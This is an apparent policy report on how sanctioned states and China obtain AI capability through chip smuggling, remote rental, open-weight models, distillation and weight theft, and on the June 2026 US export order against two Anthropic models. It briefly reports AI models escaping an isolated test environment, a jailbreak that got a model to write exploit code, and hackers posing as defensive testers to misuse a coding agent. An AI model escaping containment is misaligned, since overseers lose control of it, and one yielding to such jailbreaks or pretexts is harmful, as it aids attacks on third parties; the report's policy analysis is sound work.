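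Gerut's May 2026 Fortune article adds less than its headline might suggest. Its evidence on Nvidia's AI chips is about China, and for Russia it covers only the ordinary electronics in missiles and drones. It describes no case of a data-centre chip reaching Russia or Iran.

Iran has at least used the same kind of route for ordinary computers. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine. It had sent servers and parts there through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. Neither Liaw nor the other founders faced charges.

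Public figures on Iran's own computing capacity are sparse and old. In 2021, Iran unveiled the Simorgh supercomputer, with an announced speed of 0.56 petaflops. One server with eight H100s has about the same theoretical speed on the high-precision calculations that supercomputers normally run. North Korea publishes no comparable figure.

| State | Evidence of AI chips arriving | Evidence of capacity |
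|---|---|---|
| China | guilty pleas, indictments, market reporting | modelled estimate with a wide range |
| Russia | trade records for up to 8,900 chips | a few known machines |
| Iran | none for AI chips; a 2006 plea over ordinary servers | one announced machine from 2021 |
| North Korea | none comparable | no comparable figures |

The lack of cases is not strong evidence that no chips arrive. American investigators concentrate on China, which David Rybicki, a lawyer quoted by Gerut, calls their top priority. A small flow would also be easy to miss. One per cent of the flow to China would be 6,600 H100 equivalents, with more than five times the computing power of the three Yandex machines.

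Russia's drone programme needs few data-centre chips, so a shortage of them would slow the development of large language models more than that of drone targeting software.

### Renting chips in other countries

A developer can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Epoch AI explains that in early 2026 American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to do this if they passed sanctions checks and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. Buying chips was more restricted, because exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them in May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023.

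A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts renting computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) names Iran and North Korea among the embargoed countries, and Russia is also on the list.

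Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 per chip. Operators must combine capacity across data centres that work as one, so they cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

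A customer could still use several unconnected providers and rent hundreds of chips from each. This would be a poor way to train a very large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but it would be adequate for running many copies of a finished model. The threshold also does little about Iran or North Korea, for which even 500 H100s might be a large gain. Other US sanctions already bar American companies from serving them, but to comply, a cloud provider has to recognise the customer behind a front company.

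The strongest objection to restricting remote access is that rented chips stay under the provider's control. The provider can watch for suspicious use and cut off the customer, much as SpaceX cut off Russian users of Starlink, while nobody can recall a smuggled chip. If the restriction pushes Chinese companies from renting to smuggling, or to Chinese-made chips, the US government loses that leverage. Supporters of the restriction can answer that the leverage matters little unless someone uses it, and that customers keep the models they train on rented chips after the rental ends.

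The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Smugglers can still route chips through other countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule followed press reports that the department was ignoring smuggling. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, which The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns could favour American cloud companies and raise costs for other data centres in Thailand.

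### Location checks and other remedies

The Chip Security Act, one of several AI chip bills before Congress in May 2026, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

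Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 750 km away. A server in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip was in or near Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but they cannot make it seem closer unless they extract the key or leave the chip where it is supposed to be.

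Such a check would have exposed the replicas in the Supermicro case, since a dummy server has no key to sign with. But it would only have shown that the real chips were missing. A chip in China can keep working without responding to the check, and a chip that responds correctly from Malaysia may still be serving a Chinese customer. The checks would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors and which buyers to stop supplying.

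A stricter version would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation code. That would deal with chips that stop responding, but it would also put a remote off switch in hardware that hospitals, banks and armed forces use. Nvidia argued in 2025 that such switches would give hackers and hostile states a permanent weakness to exploit. China had just summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which suggests that customers might distrust even a simple location check. Nvidia later developed optional software that lets data-centre operators track their own chips. Because it is optional, it helps honest operators find lost equipment but does little to deter smugglers.

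Governments could also spend more on ordinary investigations. According to Gerut, the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027, which would double the export-control workforce. More investigators would help only if their superiors let them pursue cases. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported allegations that the commerce secretary and his deputies had held up investigations. The Commerce Department says it handled the Megaspeed inquiry "strictly by the book".

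## Open-weight release, distillation and theft of AI models

A sanctioned state with a few hundred smuggled AI chips could run a leading model trained by somebody else, even though it could not train one itself. Russia had to negotiate with Iran for the Shahed, but a state may not need a deal with an AI model's developer to get the model's capabilities. It could download an open-weight model, train its own model on another model's answers, or steal the weights of a closed model, which a developer keeps on its own servers and lets customers use only over the internet.

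### The Chinese open-weight models

Downloading is by far the easiest way to obtain a model, and the strongest models available for download come mainly from China. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

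Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Other leading Chinese model families include Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen.

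China's open-weight models have spread widely. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites Chinese government figures of more than 10 billion downloads for the country's open models. The number of users may be much lower, because automated systems may download the same files many times.

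Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware, though far less than training them. If each parameter takes up one byte, K3.1 Pro needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 35 of them could hold the model with no room to spare. Five eight-chip servers, worth about $1.25 million, would leave some memory for the text being processed. If the 1,111 servers that an Indian company shipped to Russia in 2024 each held eight H100s, they could run more than 200 copies of the model.

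Russians already use Chinese open-weight models. T-Bank, a large Russian bank under US and EU sanctions, built its T-Pro 2.0 language model on Qwen. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described malware that used a Qwen model to write commands and then ran them on the infected computer. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face could have cut off the hackers' access by blocking their account, but not if they had run the model on their own servers.

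There is less public evidence about Iran and North Korea. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) mentions a defendant based in Iran in a Microsoft lawsuit over stolen login keys for OpenAI's models, but the weights never left Microsoft's servers. Download statistics would not reliably show who has a model either, because someone in Tehran can use a server abroad or get a copy from a friend.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

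The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

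| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76% average comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and GLM-5.2's zero comes from The Decoder.

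K3 was clearly weaker than the leading closed models, but its one complete attack shows that it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself. The simulation was easier than a real attack because the network had no human defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a route through. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

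### How far behind the open models are

The two institutes did not estimate how many months K3 was behind the best US models, but AISI's other tests give a rough range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. K3 got further than GLM-5.2, so it was less than eight months behind. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. K3 was still well short of the best US models in July, so it was probably more than three months behind.

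The table includes other estimates of the gap from CAISI, Barry (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and the blogger thezvi (*On Kimi K3*).

| Open-weight model | Ability | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | general | at least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |
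| GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open models since January 2026 | general | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

CAISI and Epoch AI use different tests of general ability, and CAISI's figure is for a single model. On hacking, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But AISI warned that two closed models had made unusually large advances in April and that open models might take longer to match them. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 suggests the gap may have widened again.

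The autumn models are harder to rank. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (K-News, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model scored only slightly below Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to selected users, in a test by the evaluation company Vals.

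But a test on which most strong models score above 80% barely distinguishes between them. AISI has built harder tests. In one, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network, with no route left open for them, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading closed models when K3 came out, failed every time. AISI had not yet tested models from other developers, so these results don't show how far behind the Chinese models were in December.

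### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, stores its answers and adjusts the student to make those answers more likely. Suppose the prompt is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, each a word or part of a word. Training then reduces

−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

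where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The sum is small when the student would have written much the same answer. The developer never needs the teacher's weights, so protecting them does not prevent distillation.

CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write practice problems and solutions, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading is valuable for work that is hard to check automatically, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

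Many developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and OpenAI sells tools for this. CNAS objects to what it calls adversarial distillation, in which a developer in a rival country gets around a provider's restrictions to train a competing model.

### What the American companies disclosed

CNAS summarises disclosures from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with its Claude models. One network used over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract its model's reasoning, but did not name those responsible. OpenAI saw the methods used to evade its defences change as it improved them.

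Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that would be 8 to 21 times the example answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, which total 6.4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. CNAS overstates this difference as orders of magnitude.

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek got between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 dataset contains. The evidence about MiniMax is therefore much stronger than the evidence about DeepSeek.

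These numbers cover only the campaigns that the American companies detected and chose to disclose. The true total may be much higher, but the companies have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying.

### How much ability distillation transfers

Early experiments cast doubt on how much ability a model gains from training on another model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on answers from ChatGPT. The models mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Human raters liked their answers, but the training barely improved their scores on tests of factual knowledge.

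DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025) gives contrary evidence for mathematical reasoning. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek trained one version on its own attempts and another on examples from R1. The first scored 47% on a mathematics competition and the second 72.6%. Distillation therefore transferred a great deal of skill, but DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning. American companies usually hide their models' reasoning, and outsiders have to trick the models into revealing it.

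Nobody has done the same comparison for a leading Chinese model. It would mean training the model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if the developer shared the data. CNAS instead argues that companies in such a competitive market would not bother with distillation if it didn't help. That makes it likely that distillation helps, but doesn't show whether it saves them weeks or a year.

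Chinese models' pattern of strengths is also ambiguous evidence of distillation. They come closest to American models in science and programming, which may be easier to distil, but CNAS acknowledges that the developers could have concentrated on those skills because they are useful. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Moonshot then raised its hacking score from 33.3% to 81% in about three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the general improvement to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. If that is right, Moonshot could develop the missing skills itself, though it might have used another company's model to help grade the practice.

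### Proposals against distillation

The trade in access to closed models resembles the diversion of drone parts. "Transfer stations" resell access to American models in China, usually through servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. Another service lists the cost of replacing banned accounts as a business expense. These resellers also carry everyday requests for translation or programming help, so a distillation campaign is hard to detect in their traffic.

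CNAS wants American AI and cloud companies to share warning signs through an industry forum, including coded fingerprints that identify suspicious prompts without revealing their text. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would first assure the companies that this sharing does not break competition or privacy law. The National Security Agency would help identify the people behind suspicious accounts.

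CNAS also proposes putting the resellers on the US export blacklist. That alone might achieve little, because the Commerce Department does not treat letting customers query a model over the internet as an export. CNAS therefore asks for an emergency order that would let the president bar American companies from serving named foreign developers, with full financial sanctions if the developers persist.

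Sharing information should help most when a campaign spreads its requests over several companies. However, some of the software that distributes the requests is free and runs on the user's own computer, so a government has no intermediary to blacklist. The prompts must still reach the model, so its provider can watch for them.

A sanctioned state may not need to distil an American model itself. If a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, anyone in Russia or Iran can download that model, with whatever abilities it acquired. They can also train their own models on its answers, without using fraudulent accounts or risking being cut off.

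### Stealing closed weights

Someone who wants to run a stolen model needs its weights, the details of its network structure, and software that can run it. The weights are the hardest of these to get. If the developer encrypts them, the thief also needs the keys or access to a computer while it is using the weights.

The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. Copying 2.8 terabytes takes about eight hours at 100 megabytes per second, but 32 days at one megabyte per second. A company can therefore slow a theft by limiting how fast data may leave the servers that hold its weights, as Anthropic began doing in May 2025. A thief could shorten the transfer by storing each number less precisely, but the copied model would perform somewhat worse.

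*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 types of attack, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware. It also sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a company should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers that the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
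| 3 | criminal organisations and disloyal employees |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND considered level 5 of its security scale out of reach at the time and thought companies would need government help to achieve it. Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 standard would stop state programmes that specifically target the company. CNAS wrote in 2026 that American developers had invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes against disloyal employees, but it did not assess the results. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, so it is hard for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale.

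One incident suggests that even a leading developer can misjudge its defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. Nobody stole weights, but a thief would also need to get them out of a protected network through a gap the company had overlooked.

The best-known leaks did not require a state's resources. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he worked with Chinese companies. Those files were closer to the know-how that Iran sold to Russia than to a finished model.

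Open-weight models make stealing closed models less worthwhile. If the best open model is four to eight months behind the best closed one, a thief gains a lead of only that length. For most purposes, Iran or North Korea would do better to download an open model such as Kimi. A closed model with exceptional hacking ability is more worth stealing, because a few months' lead could be enough to break into many systems before their owners fix the vulnerabilities.

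### The dispute over open release

AISI describes benefits of open weights as well as risks. A hospital or ministry can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study the model's internals, which AISI does in some of its own safety work. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI paid roughly $85 for one long attack simulation with Claude Opus 4.5, while it estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

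Woodward and Rogoyski add a political benefit of open models, which countries without their own leading developers can use as insurance against losing access to American ones. A US government order in June 2026 showed that this loss of access is a real possibility. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that American rules against them would let other countries take the lead. Open-weight models also benefit defenders, as when Hugging Face used them to help fend off OpenAI's escaped models.

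The main objection to open-weight release is that once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or fix its weak safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

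Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before release by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This is probably harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user would have to teach it the missing skills. But a version without those cuts scored 90.5% on an exploit test, compared with 81% for the published model. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the published model is still far better at hacking than K3 was.

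Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if one developer withheld a model's weights. If a rival publishes a similar model a month later, withholding them achieves little and deprives the public of a useful tool. If nobody else is close, it could give defenders months to repair their systems. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as that kind of preparation time. The time is most useful to organisations that get early access to the closed models and can fix the flaws they find, which many small companies and poorer countries cannot do.

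### China as the supplier

Controlling AI models runs into much the same problem in China as controlling drone parts. Western governments can sanction a Chinese developer, but they cannot stop it from publishing its models. One argument published in Just Security is that China's open models expose the limits of a strategy built on controlling bottlenecks. Limited access to chips still affects how quickly Chinese developers can train new models and how many copies a sanctioned state can run. That constraint may be weakening, since the Chinese company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The White House has alleged that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips.

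Chinese parts exporters earn large mark-ups on sales to Russia, but Moonshot earns nothing directly when someone in Moscow downloads its model. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives other reasons for releasing models openly, including international influence and a wish to undercut American companies' paid models. Tech Policy Press adds that open release attracts investors and talented staff, and that a company short of chips struggles to serve many customers itself.

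Beijing has begun to tighten its own rules. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover models deployed abroad but not internet access to models running in China. US officials also worry about internet access, because it can be used to distill models.

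The proposal does not amount to a ban on open release. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to publish models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the government announced the proposal.

If Beijing restricted releases, the effect would be slower than a ban on drone engines, because a Russian user who already has K3.1 Pro would lose only the next version. That user could fall further behind over time, but China would have to stop open publication altogether, because a company that posts weights publicly cannot keep them from Russia, Iran or North Korea.

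## The June 2026 US export order on two AI models

A government can cut off a closed model's users by giving its developer an order. The United States first used export law this way on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

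### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US government had tried once before to control exports of AI models, but that attempt concerned copies of the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control-list entry for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would take 10,000 H100 chips 58 days to perform that many at their top speed on 8-bit numbers. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and that officials would have started from a presumption of denial.

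In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule, which legally remained in effect. The entry on weights was therefore still in effect in June 2026, although several commentaries on the June order treat the 2025 announcement as a repeal. The entry would not have applied to ordinary users of Fable, because they never receive the weights.

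### What the letter ordered

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that certain exports now require a licence. The letter is confidential, takes effect at once and avoids the public comment period usual for a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

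The letter to Anthropic was far broader, applying to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

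Lutnick's stated reason matched the second ground. He wrote that officials feared foreign military intelligence services could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not give evidence for this fear or explain why a rule about a few countries' intelligence services should also apply to a Canadian programmer.

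### The dispute over the jailbreak

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

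The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, presented it. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyberweapon, and the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted by Fox Business also blamed the company's response (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

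Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

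According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company later tested on the same tasks could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is correct, the order did not keep the abilities described in that report from anyone who could use one of those models.

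That does not fully answer the government's concern, because another jailbreak might unlock more. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had tested them to the same standard. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

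### What changed before the withdrawal

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of hacking. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government thus negotiated several commitments that no statute required.

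Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low for added ability. It might score higher for ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix code is a fairly obvious approach. The weight given to each score would therefore matter a great deal in a similar case.

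### Is access to a model an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an export control on AI might cover, which differ in whom they reach and how well they fit existing law.

| What the control covers | Whom it reaches | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | anyone who receives a copy, including foreign employees | few, since weights resemble other controlled technology |
| Dangerous answers | users who receive information needed for a controlled item | the letter named no such answers or items |
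| Access to the running model | every foreign user | Commerce has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The letter covered access, which is the hardest of the three to justify. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule distinguished potential access to a technology from its release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code.

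According to the essay, Commerce will probably argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing the technology, because foreign developers can extract the model's abilities through distillation. The essay's counterargument is a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the rule on disclosures to foreigners inside the United States still exempts object code. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code can be an export.

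A bill in Congress also suggests that the department lacked this power. The bill would authorise controls on remote access, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. Mayer Brown takes the bill to mean that the department needs new authority. But legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying the department's authority over cloud services.

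No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. With no ruling against it, the department could send another such letter, and the next recipient would also have to choose between complying at once and risking penalties.

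### US rules on models at the end of 2026

The United States ended 2026 without a specific export control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule of 19 November deleted the 2025 entry that controlled them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) instead limits remote computing by licensing the chips, so the department does not have to show that using a model remotely is an export.

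The general export rules and the sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea still apply, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. The remote-access bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

Before a model's release, the government relies mainly on cooperation. According to Compliance Week, a presidential order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give them up to 30 days of early access. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Developers have more reason to agree to a voluntary request after what happened to Anthropic.

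Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable alternative: the department could publish the technical features that make a model worrying and list them in a temporary control category. The department used such a category in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies in proportion to the problem.

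### How useful the order was against sanctioned states

The order could stop a hacker who relied on an account with Anthropic, and state hackers have used such accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers had told the model it was doing defensive security testing. Amazon's technique also made its request look like ordinary defensive work, which makes the government's concern easier to understand.

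Anthropic disabled both models within hours of the order, which cut off every account, and no customer had a copy that would keep working. But much of the order's effect came from the company being unable to tell American users from foreign ones. If it had been able to check identity documents, a Russian intelligence officer with a stolen American identity might have kept access while a Canadian customer lost it. American sanctions already restricted service to Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the order would have made the most difference against people who hid their location or used a middleman.

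Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. A hacker who lost access to Fable could therefore try another American company's model. He could also run an open-weight model on his own servers, where an order to Anthropic has no effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 less than four weeks after the order ended. The order also could not recover stolen weights or answers already collected for distillation.

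The eighteen-day suspension was also short compared with the roughly four to eight months by which the best open models trailed the best closed ones. A longer suspension could have given defenders time to repair their systems, but only if they kept access to the stronger model while attackers lost it. For the first two weeks, the order cut off defenders' access to Mythos too.

### The cost to users and allies

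American businesses lost both models even though the order was aimed at foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski describe companies that had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop work midway. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* complained that the government had taken the best tools away from cyber defenders. The restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees also risked excluding some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

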